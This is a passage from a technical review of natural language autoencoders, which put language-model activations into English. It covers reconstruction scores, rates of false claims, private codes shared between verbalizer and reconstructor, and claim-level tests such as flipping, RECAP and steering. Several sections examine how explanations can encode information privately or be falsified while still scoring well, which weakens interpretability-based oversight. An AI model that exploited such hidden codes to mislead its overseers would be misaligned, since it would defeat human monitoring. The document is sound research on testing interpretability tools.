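FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Four invented activations with two entries each can show the arithmetic, though real activations have thousands. All four have length 1, and their average is (0.6, 0.6).

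| Activation h | Reconstruction ĥ | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.28 |

FVE = 1 − 0.06/0.28 ≈ 0.79

This is a high score, but the second reconstruction is worse than guessing the average, with an error of 0.08 compared with 0.04 for the average. That error barely lowers the overall score because most of the variance comes from the first and last activations, which the reconstructor gets nearly right.

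The FVE also depends on which activations we compute it on. If we evaluate the same reconstructor only on the two middle activations, the average activation is (0.7, 0.7), the average squared distance from that average is 0.02, and the average error is 0.04. The FVE is then 1 − 0.04/0.02 = −1, although neither reconstruction has changed. So a reconstructor with a high FVE on varied texts may score lower on very similar ones, such as a shop's refund requests.

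Some researchers report cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Denamganaï writes the training objective in this form and notes that it discards the reconstruction's length. For vectors of length 1, the squared error equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so the average cosine in the example is 0.97. This is higher than the FVE of 0.79 because always guessing the average direction would already give a cosine of 0.85, whereas the FVE measures only the improvement over guessing the average.

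Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically measured an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and their finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of the steps raised it by about the same amount. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. For Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 7B, the model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* lists an FVE of 0.752 on the training data, which was half conversations and half web pages.

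Šekrst and Geld point out that the FVE compares vectors, and that an FVE of 0.75 is compatible with any share of true sentences in the explanations. The figures above therefore don't measure the share of claims that are correct.

### The case for the score

The main practical advantage of reconstruction is that it needs no labels. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, need training examples with known answers. In practice, those answers come from something like an instruction that researchers put in the prompt, which limits what the training can cover. An NLA can train on activations from any text.

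An NLA also doesn't need a question. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data. They find it hard to imagine a question that would have produced the same clue from an activation oracle. A direct question about Russian might have prompted the oracle to guess.

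Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether better reconstruction brings more informative explanations. They used five settings where they knew something that the activation should encode, and a grader checked whether the explanation revealed it. One setting concerned traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the conversation implies but doesn't state. In another, which Bazzani and Mossing describe, the model processed about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. The square marked either the correct option in every question or a wrong option in every question, and the explanation had to show which.

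For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, performance on the five tests improved as FVE rose during training. This is evidence for the score, because training never rewarded the verbalizer for passing them. But some gains were small. On the classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers suggest that the activation may lack some of the information the test requires, that the test may be noisy, or that some information may be hard to put into words.

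The verbalizer already scored 83% when reconstruction training began, because of its warm start on Claude's summaries. Reconstruction training then raised the FVE by a large amount but the score by only three points. On this test at least, most of what makes the explanations informative came from imitating summaries.

A further experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four stages of its training and retrained each version to answer questions about activations. All four did better than a plain copy of Opus 4.6 with the same retraining, so the verbalizer had learned something general about interpreting activations. But more training for reconstruction did not steadily improve the results, and the version from just after the warm start sometimes did best. Models that had first learned only to reproduce the tokens before an activation were often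 as good and took less compute to train. The researchers treat these results cautiously because rewording a question could shift a score by ten points in either direction.

It is also unclear how much of an explanation comes from the activation, because the verbalizer is a full language model and can draw its own conclusions. If the activation shows only that someone is asking about drug doses for patients, the verbalizer might add that the user is a nurse. The grader would count this as a trait recovered from the activation, even if the original model never inferred it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this kind of added inference their most serious worry about faithfulness.

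A language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests. Bazzani and Mossing looked for tasks where it would not. They asked Qwen3 8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a prose passage, or the first language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that gave away the answer. Across 32 wordings of the questions, Qwen was nearly always more accurate when given NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than when given the document itself. A model's activations can evidently contain information that the model doesn't report when asked.

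The advantage depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the documents, which leaves less for explanations to add. Results also declined later in training on some tests, including the one on the period of a prose passage. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced details about the period with ones more useful to the reconstructor.

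### Private codes and copying

The reconstruction error can be low even if the text makes no sense to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the verbalizer had developed a private code that only the reconstructor can interpret, or was copying out the original text. Either would let the pair of models score well without explaining anything.

To look for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and measured how far the FVE fell. These changes should destroy information hidden in the choice of words or the order of the points. All three caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of a private code in the Claude NLAs.

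Two other changes reduced the FVE substantially, and this effect may have grown later in training. In one, a model rewrote the explanation to make it coherent, removing claims that contradicted each other. In the other, it cut the explanation to two or three sentences. Both changes remove information, so the researchers reasonably decline to treat the drop as evidence of a code. But the coherence result also means that removing contradictions from an explanation would lower its score while making it easier for people to read.

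The paraphrase and translation tests can also detect only codes that depend on the wording. They would miss a consistent relabelling, such as describing every vase from Lisbon as a teapot from Porto, because the French translation would still mention the teapot.

Denamganaï tested whether a verbalizer shares a private code with its own reconstructor by keeping the NLA's explanations and changing the reconstructor. The candidates were short, true descriptions of conversations and versions of them with one or two false claims. Each reconstructor converted the explanation and the candidates into activations, and ranked the candidates by how close their activations were to the explanation's. If the verbalizer and its reconstructor shared a private code, that reconstructor should rank the true description higher than another NLA's reconstructor would.

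For the Qwen2.5 7B explanations, Qwen's own reconstructor had no advantage over the one trained for Gemma 3 12B. For Gemma's explanations, the gain over a baseline with shuffled explanations was 12 percentage points larger with Gemma's own reconstructor. That advantage reversed when the true description was a paraphrase, which Denamganaï could not explain. The evidence for a private code is therefore mixed for Gemma's NLA and absent for Qwen's. Finding no sign of a private code on the Claude models doesn't rule one out for an NLA trained on another model.

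The Claude NLAs' explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the source text. They cannot reproduce all of it, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. The researchers suggest that, within this limit, describing the model's processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does.

However, a tool that only repeated the end of the user's message could score fairly well on this measure. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text instead of an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 for Qwen3 8B. That is within the range of the finished Claude NLAs, though scores from different models are not strictly comparable.

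Their standard NLA did not behave like this. The longest run it shared with the source text averaged 2.8 tokens. When they gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one, the average rose to 11.2 and the FVE was about 0.8. The extra copying did not clearly harm performance on their other tests, so they don't currently regard it as a major problem. The overlap is easy to measure, and reporting it alongside an FVE makes the FVE easier to interpret.

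### The sources of readability

The warm start stopped the garbled but high-scoring explanations seen in some early runs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably still produce a private code eventually. Writing quality declined steadily even in their successful runs, which did not surprise them because nothing in the training rewards good writing. The rate of false claims about the source text stayed roughly flat.

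Their experiments with the reward show that readability can change while the FVE stays the same. They took the logarithm of the error before using it as the reward, originally to limit the influence of a few extreme activations in Gemma. In informal tests without the logarithm, training was slower and results on one kind of test were slightly lower, but at the same FVE the explanations were substantially better written and more coherent.

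Šekrst and Geld attribute the fluent English of NLA explanations to the warm start and the KL penalty, and the evidence supports them. The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write like Claude summarising a text, and the penalty slows its drift from that style. FVE doesn't measure either effect, so a team could weaken the penalty, gain a few points of FVE and produce explanations that people find harder to use. Anyone choosing between NLAs should ask what the warm-start summaries looked like and how strong the penalty was, and should read a sample of explanations from the exact version they would use.

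## Mostly false explanations that still reconstruct well

The reconstructor can recover the right activation even from a false explanation, like the one about the teapot from Porto. Researchers have counted the true and false claims in the explanations of several NLAs, and in most of these NLAs a large majority of the claims are false.

### Claim accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims in the NLA's explanations that it could check against the text, judged whether each was true, and sorted them by how specific they were. For example, a claim that the passage concerns records of the Joseon dynasty is about its theme, a claim that it mentions a man named Jungjong is about an entity, and an alleged quotation is a detail.

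Zhang and Turner (2026) found in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that the text supported 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details. A reader who relied on a name or quotation from this NLA would be misled about three times in four.

Most of the false claims stayed close to the subject. For example, the verbalizer wrote that the Korean passage cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, but the passage did not cite them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore read explanations for their themes and trust a specific claim more if it recurs.

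As the FVE rose during training, this NLA's accuracy stayed roughly flat. In smaller models, accuracy fell.

### A warm start made of false statements

To test how much an NLA's explanations depend on the summaries in its warm start, Zhang and Turner trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B with Anthropic's released code, varying only those summaries between runs. They used 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000, and their unmodified run reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

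Two of their runs tested whether training removes useless text. In one, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every explanation with it. Reconstruction training ran for 780 iterations and removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100. Because the sentence never changed, it didn't help reconstruction. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so the verbalizer earned more reward by using the space for something else.

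For the other run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. This was harder to separate from the content, but only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 iterations, and 0.6% after 200. At the end, two explanations in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, including one about a graduate of Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for it.

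False claims are harder to remove, because they can vary with the activation. In the main experiment, Claude had to identify the features of a text that mattered most for predicting the next words, and then write something related but false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, and that the workshop required silk, glue, scissors and plastic. Claude still quoted the final word correctly, as it almost always did.

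The reconstructor learned much less from these summaries than from normal ones, but reconstruction training then made up nearly all of the difference.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE from the verbalizer's explanations, at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
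| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 graded the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts and gave partial credit for partly true claims. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text. They avoid the word "true" because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

The finished NLAs differ by only 0.02 in FVE, but one has about eleven times the other's share of plausible claims. Training for reconstruction also cut the normal NLA's share of plausible claims by almost two-thirds. However, 92% of one NLA's claims and 99% of the other's are implausible, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mostly truthful NLA would score higher than both.

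The two sets of explanations look alike. One test text, about strength training, broke off at "exer". The normal verbalizer described marketing for rehabilitation exercise for elderly and disabled people, and the other verbalizer described a book about exercise. Both identified the final fragment but got nearly all other details wrong.

Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 has an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of these, but its claims are far more accurate. Zhang and Turner take this as another sign that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee plausibility. The comparison is loose, since the NLAs explain different models and different judges graded the claims, and it doesn't suggest that a lower FVE makes an NLA more truthful.

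### Separate scores for utility, source support and writing

Lek and colleagues score an explanation's utility, source support and writing separately, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge of all three.

The utility judge receives the explanation and a question, but not the source text. Depending on the question, it classifies the source (for example by topic, sentiment or tense), picks the true next 32 tokens from ten candidates, or predicts whether the explained model answered, refused or asked for clarification. The source-support judge receives the explanation and the source. It splits the explanation into claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and it must quote the source for the first two verdicts. The writing judge receives only the explanation and counts unclear wording, internal contradictions and needless repetition.

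One source text gives Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer for Qwen gave three different real names for him in a single passage: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge marked the invented names as contradicted, and the writing judge marked their inconsistency as a defect. A utility judge could still infer from the passage that the source text is about somebody's real name.

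Lek and colleagues applied the judges to the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The first two scores in the table are accuracies. The behaviour score is an F1 score averaged over the three possible responses, where F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. The last column gives the share of the explanation's tokens that belong to false or unsupported claims.

| Explained model | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour | False or unsupported claims | Tokens in those claims |
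|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The source supported only about 7% of the claims in the Qwen explanations, yet the utility judge used them to pick the right continuation from ten options 98% of the time. The writing judge found between 1.8 and 2.5 defects per explanation across the four NLAs.

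To see how these properties change during training, Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and another open model, Apertus v1.5 8B. They combined two of the measures into an index:

I(t) = ½ × [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

Here R is the share of false or unsupported claims, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and t is the training step, so the index starts at 1. Over training, the index's correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

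These correlations are less striking than they look, because any two quantities that rise during the same run will correlate, whatever the reason. Most of the index's rise also comes from worse writing. The share of false or unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level, while the number of writing defects roughly doubled or more. In the retrained NLAs, accuracy does get worse as reconstruction improves, as Zhang and Turner found, but by less than the index might suggest.

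The explanations also became more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues measured this with pairs of similar texts, like the ones about Alice and Bob lending a book. After the warm start, the judge typically gave the right answer two to three times as much probability with the matching explanation as with the similar text's explanation. Within a few hundred updates, the ratio was between three and eleven. The ratio partly depends on how strongly the other text's explanation pointed to the wrong answer. With the matching explanation alone, the judge's typical probability for the right answer rose from 0.60–0.67 to 0.68–0.82. Guessing between the two answers would give 0.5.

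### The last token and the theme

Mostly false explanations reconstruct well partly because they usually contain a true fragment that matters more to the reconstruction than the rest. Explanations for the open models tend to have three parts. The opening describes the kind of document, the middle quotes or paraphrases the surrounding text, and the end names the last token and predicts what comes next. One researcher deleted parts of the explanations from Anthropic's NLA for Gemma 3 12B and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting the end raised the error sharply, while deleting the other two parts together hardly changed it.

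Zhang and Turner found the same thing with the opposite approach. They cut the warm-start summaries to their last paragraph and trained an NLA on those. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after only 540 iterations, close to the full version's 0.70.

An activation depends heavily on the token at its own position, so naming that token helps reconstruction a lot. In the Gemma experiment, activations at whole words were easy to reconstruct, while those at spaces and punctuation marks were hard, probably because a comma can appear in almost any context. Bazzani and Mossing also trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and its score of 0.64 is consistent with this account.

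The false warm start left the important fragment intact, because Claude kept quoting the final words correctly. The plausibility rates may barely reflect this, because a judge that grades whole claims may well mark a statement as false even when it contains the fragment the reconstructor needs. In the strength-training example, the normal verbalizer placed the correct fragment "exer" inside an invented phrase, "requiring an exercer".

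Another experiment shows how much of an explanation the reconstructor can do without. A researcher trained several NLAs for Qwen3 8B with a penalty on length:

reward = reconstruction reward − λ × number of tokens

With λ at 0.001, the explanations were 28% shorter than without the penalty, and the FVE was about the same. With λ at 0.002, they were around 40% shorter and the FVE fell by only 0.015. At the highest setting, 0.03, the verbalizer usually just repeated the last few words of the text, and occasionally wrote nothing. Some of the reduction came from terser wording, so the experiment doesn't show that 40% of the content is useless. The researcher had mistakenly left the reconstructor frozen in these runs, but got similar results after repeating two of the settings with it properly trained.

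The warm start does not need to use summaries. In a quick follow-up to Zhang and Turner's work, a verbalizer was instead trained in its warm start to copy out the last 64 tokens of each text. It copied badly, and its FVE after the warm start was only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a normal run. After reconstruction training, both runs reached an FVE of about 0.67. For a text about paleo recipes, the verbalizer invented a passage on the same subject that ended on the correct fragment, "macaron".

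The false parts of an explanation can also contain information. Zhang and Turner suggest that invented claims may vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. The names for Jonn Hart show how this could work. Gellell and Ellzell are wrong, but they look a lot like Grizzell.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an NLA for Qwen3.6 27B, measures how much reconstruction depends on the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations. A language model judged about 90% of these details to be unsupported. Replacing them with others of the same type, such as Austin for Redmond, lowered the FVE by an average of 0.219 over 400 explanations, while rewriting the topic and style but keeping the details lowered it by only 0.072. For Anthropic's released NLAs the difference was larger, with drops of 0.394 and 0.103. The reconstructor clearly relies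 on these details, but some of the replaced quotations may have quoted the last token correctly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of false names from that of correct quotations.

False claims that fit a text's theme are enough to tell it from other texts, but they are much less helpful to a reader who must tell a true account from a nearly true one. Denamganaï tested both tasks with the accounts of conversations used in the test for a private code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received an explanation and had to pick the true account from nine. It did well when the eight wrong accounts described other conversations. When they were altered copies of the true account, it did little better than with a shuffled explanation. In this harder test, the right explanation closed 12% of the gap between the shuffled-explanation score and a perfect score for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. The conversation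 itself closed between 92% and 100%. This result supports the distinction Šekrst and Geld draw between identifying an activation and describing it.

### Small models, automated judges and unsupported claims

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Zhang and Turner studied one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a small training set, and they say their doubts about NLAs depend on the results holding at larger scale. Accuracy does seem to improve with size. In the table of released NLAs, those for the two larger models made fewer false or unsupported claims than those for the two smaller ones. The NLA for Opus 4.6 appears to do even better, though about three-quarters of its specific claims were still false. An NLA for a newer model may improve on that.

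Language models also did nearly all of the grading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found Haiku 4.5 generally reliable, but it put some claims in the wrong category. Judge errors probably don't explain rates as extreme as those for Qwen2.5 7B. Opus 4.8 found 7.6% of claims plausible in the NLA Zhang and Turner trained for this model, and DeepSeek found 7.4% supported in the one Anthropic released. The close agreement is partly luck, because Opus skipped claims it could not check, while DeepSeek counted claims without support in the source against the NLA. The NLA Lek and colleagues trained for the same model did somewhat better, with about 16% of its claims supported.

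A deeper objection is that a claim can be false of the text and still describe the activation. A model that has just processed a passage about Joseon records might well represent the dynasty's annals even if the passage never names them, and a verbalizer that mentioned the annals would then be describing the activation correctly. All of these rates measure only whether claims match the text. Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation and predictions of what comes next, and they say their measure covers only source support.

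There is some independent evidence that at least the themes come from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA explanations with the SAE features active in the same activations and generally found strong agreement. But features tend to stand for broad concepts, so they can rarely confirm a particular name or quotation.

The objection probably applies to only a minority of the false claims. The activation is unlikely to have encoded three different wrong names for Jonn Hart. More likely, it encoded his name vaguely and the verbalizer filled in the rest. The false warm start is also hard to reconcile with the objection. Zhang and Turner's two NLAs gave conflicting accounts of the same activation, one describing marketing and the other a book. At most one can be right, yet their FVEs were nearly equal.

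These errors matter most because they cast doubt on claims that nobody can check against the text, such as that the model suspects a test or is hiding something. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts might treat the absence of a suspicious explanation as clearing the model.

### Rewarding true claims

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes an NLA trained with a new reward for accuracy, which included the share of names and numbers in the explanation that also appeared in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. If good reconstruction required false claims, the new reward would have lowered the FVE.

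The same experiment also roughly tested whether the explanations got better for a reader. Ordinary reconstruction training had raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but ten language-model judges preferred the later explanations only 54.5% of the time, which is compatible with no preference. They preferred the explanations trained with the accuracy reward 83.6% of the time. The experiment used only one NLA, with a fairly low FVE, and the check looks only for exact matches, so a verbalizer can pass it by copying names from the text. Still, the experiment showed a large gain in accuracy with almost no change in FVE, which Zhang and Turner's comparison did not.

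Bazzani and Mossing used a broader check on Qwen3 8B. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 1 to 9 by comparing it with the source text and four sampled continuations. They added this score to the reconstruction reward for the last 50 iterations of training, and the accuracy of claims about the text improved substantially.

When false claims were penalised throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. One source text was about a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event, probably at a university, that involved Korean language or culture. That description is accurate, but it would fit many other texts.

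The brief version also had a drawback. Bazzani and Mossing test their NLAs by adding a concept to the model's activations while it processes an unrelated text, then checking whether the verbalizer mentions the concept. It did so less often after the accuracy training. This makes sense, because an injected concept is in the activation but not in the text, and the new reward penalises claims that the text contradicts. Lek and colleagues avoid supervision from the source text because it would steer explanations away from information that only the activation contains. Their method, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstruction reward instead.

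## Testing single claims, and what squared error cannot see

An overall reconstruction score doesn't indicate which claims in an explanation to believe. To test a single claim, researchers delete it, replace it with an alternative, or edit it and use the edit to steer the model being explained.

### Deleting a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. In theory, a claim that doesn't reflect the activation contributes little to rebuilding it, so deleting it should raise the error only slightly. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims raised it more when they were related to the text. The pattern was noisy in individual explanations, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak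 verifier of single claims.

Šekrst and Geld doubt that this experiment measures truth. They argue that if the error tracked truth, a false claim would count the same whether or not it was close to the subject. We would expect the observed order if the reconstructor responds to closeness, because true claims are usually the closest and so would matter most. For example, deleting the teapot from Porto would probably raise the error a lot, and anyone who took that as a sign of truth would conclude that the customer had bought a teapot.

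The experiment also covered only claims about the source text, not claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

### Flipping a claim

Deleting a claim also shortens the explanation and can leave it disjointed. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026), Hiskias Dingeto used a more controlled edit, the flip, which changes what one claim asserts and leaves the rest of the text alone. The score is a cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. The effect of a flip is

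drop = (score with the original explanation) − (score with the flipped claim)

and a claim is grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold.

Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share stayed low at thresholds of 0.02 (4.2%) and 0.10 (1.6%).

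The quality of the edits matters much more. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid flips only 68% of the time. It also often rewrote surrounding material, which made grounding look about seven times as common. The model used for the reported results made valid flips 99% of the time. A simpler test replaces the claim with neutral filler words and needs no editor. Its results matched those of the flips almost perfectly on which claims were grounded.

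The 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to single claims. In a control with topics that the activation was known to encode, Dingeto could recover the topic from reconstruction scores only 28% of the time. However, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found that replacing all of an explanation's names, numbers and quotations together lowered the FVE sharply. Both results can be true if the details overlap. For example, changing one of the three wrong names for Jonn Hart would leave two others that resemble Grizzell. So an ungrounded claim may still contribute to the score as part of a group.

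Much of the specific information may be missing from the activation. Dingeto trained probes (linear classifiers) to recover facts about the text from single activations. After correcting for chance, they were about 18% accurate on the general topic and 6% on specific facts. For 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token, Dingeto also applied the model's output layer directly to the activation. The correct value was among the 50 highest-ranked tokens in 0.6% of cases, rising to 10% near the end of the model. If the activation doesn't contain a name, the most a better verbalizer can learn is to leave it out.

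### Claims that are grounded and false

A flip shows whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, but not whether the claim is true. Dingeto studied how dependence relates to truth in a setting where every fact is known, using small language models trained on 120,000 template stories. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation at a fixed sentence after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

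In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she will later juggle and find a bead. The NLA produced an explanation with a score of 0.94, which made these claims:

| Claim | Correct value | Drop when flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true, not grounded |
| market | forest | 0.10 | false, grounded |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 | false, grounded |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 | false, grounded |
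| shell | bead | 0.00 | false, not grounded |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. One of the false claims, "paint", concerned something that hadn't happened yet. The verbalizer and reconstructor were using these words as a private code, in which "market" helps identify the activation even though it doesn't refer to a market. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

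To check that a code is private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. The share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23% for the parts of the story where codes had formed. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop can't be explained by the new reconstructor being worse overall. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded sentences, gave nearly the same result.

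A code like this is a small, real example of Denamganaï's relabelling, in which the words change their meaning but every reconstruction score stays the same. With V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and σ for the relabelling, the two changes cancel:

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The template stories make codes easy to form because they use only a few dozen words and their explanations follow a fixed pattern. Denamganaï found weaker evidence of codes in NLAs for full-sized models by exchanging their reconstructors. In Dingeto's test of the Qwen NLA, explanations kept 89% of their score when paraphrased, but only 4% when their content words were covered. This is evidence against a code in the exact wording, but not against a consistent relabelling.

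### Training the explained model

Dingeto tried to fix the problem by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but mainly because the verbalizer packaged its sentences differently, and the flip test showed no improvement. Training the explained model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions was harmful, because information missing from the reconstructions tended to disappear from the activations too, and even newly trained probes could no longer recover it.

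The method that worked, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the explained model to keep chosen content readable. Developers choose the content in advance, such as whether certain words occurred recently. During training, small linear predictors try to recover it from the activations, and their errors count towards the model's own loss:

total loss = next-token loss + w × predictors' loss

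The weight w sets how much readability counts. The targets come from the text, not from an NLA, so the verbalizer and reconstructor cannot meet them by using a private code.

In the template stories, separately trained probes then recovered the chosen content perfectly. New NLAs described it correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. The model's next-token loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

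The results for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, were more modest. With 64 chosen words, probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a present word above an absent one, so guessing gives 0.5. The loss rose by 0.010 nats with 64 words, which is indistinguishable from zero, but by 0.14 to 0.20 with 512 words. When a new verbalizer named words from the text, it was right 44% of the time, up from 6%. Probes could now recover the content easily, but much of it still didn't reach the English explanation. Grounded but false words also remained common.

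RECAP's gain also has to be maintained. Most of it was lost after 250 steps of further training without the predictors, but applying them at every tenth step preserved most of it. The benefit didn't extend to words outside the chosen set, so it wouldn't help someone investigating the refund for the vase unless the set included presents. Content can also be readable without affecting behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activation where the content was stored, the model's behaviour barely changed.

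RECAP is useful in practice because it lets a probe check an explanation's claims about the chosen content. On Pythia, a probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Measuring reconstruction can't replace this check, because someone can deliberately falsify an explanation and keep most of its reconstruction score.

### Editing a claim and steering the model

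Deletion and flipping show how the reconstructor responds to a claim. To find out how the explained model responds, researchers have to change its activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the carrot, where the NLA had described a verse that would end on "rabbit". They edited the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction:

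Δ = (reconstruction from the edited text) − (reconstruction from the original text)

They then added this direction to the real activation h at the line break, scaled to a chosen fraction α of the activation's length:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was at least 0.5, Claude stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

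The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number, although it always gave an odd one without the formula. The researchers changed mentions of reward in the explanation to mentions of penalty and steered only at the token that ends the formula. Odd answers became much more common than when they steered with a random direction, and every answer was still a number. Because the edit didn't add the answer to the explanation, the researchers conclude that the explanation captures a belief that comes before the choice of number. They warn that Claude's behaviour on this prompt is brittle and apparently doesn't replicate through the public interface.

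### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits change behaviour but dispute what this shows. In their account, an explanation can contain identifying clauses, which pick out the state the model is in, and characterising clauses, which describe what that state does. In their example of a state that fires on "sorry" and "unfortunately", the characterising clause is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the list of words, deleting the characterising clause does not worsen the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstruction.

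Their other example comes from earlier research on how Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found features for Texas that became active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps a reader see how the model got from the question to the answer. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would give both the same score. Unlike a reconstruction score, the California experiment could have refuted the proposed role of the Texas features.

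Šekrst and Geld therefore interpret the reward experiment more weakly. The direction Δ contains the content of the edit, so Claude may respond to it much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The result shows that the state is causally connected to the choice. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, and steering would affect all three in the same way.

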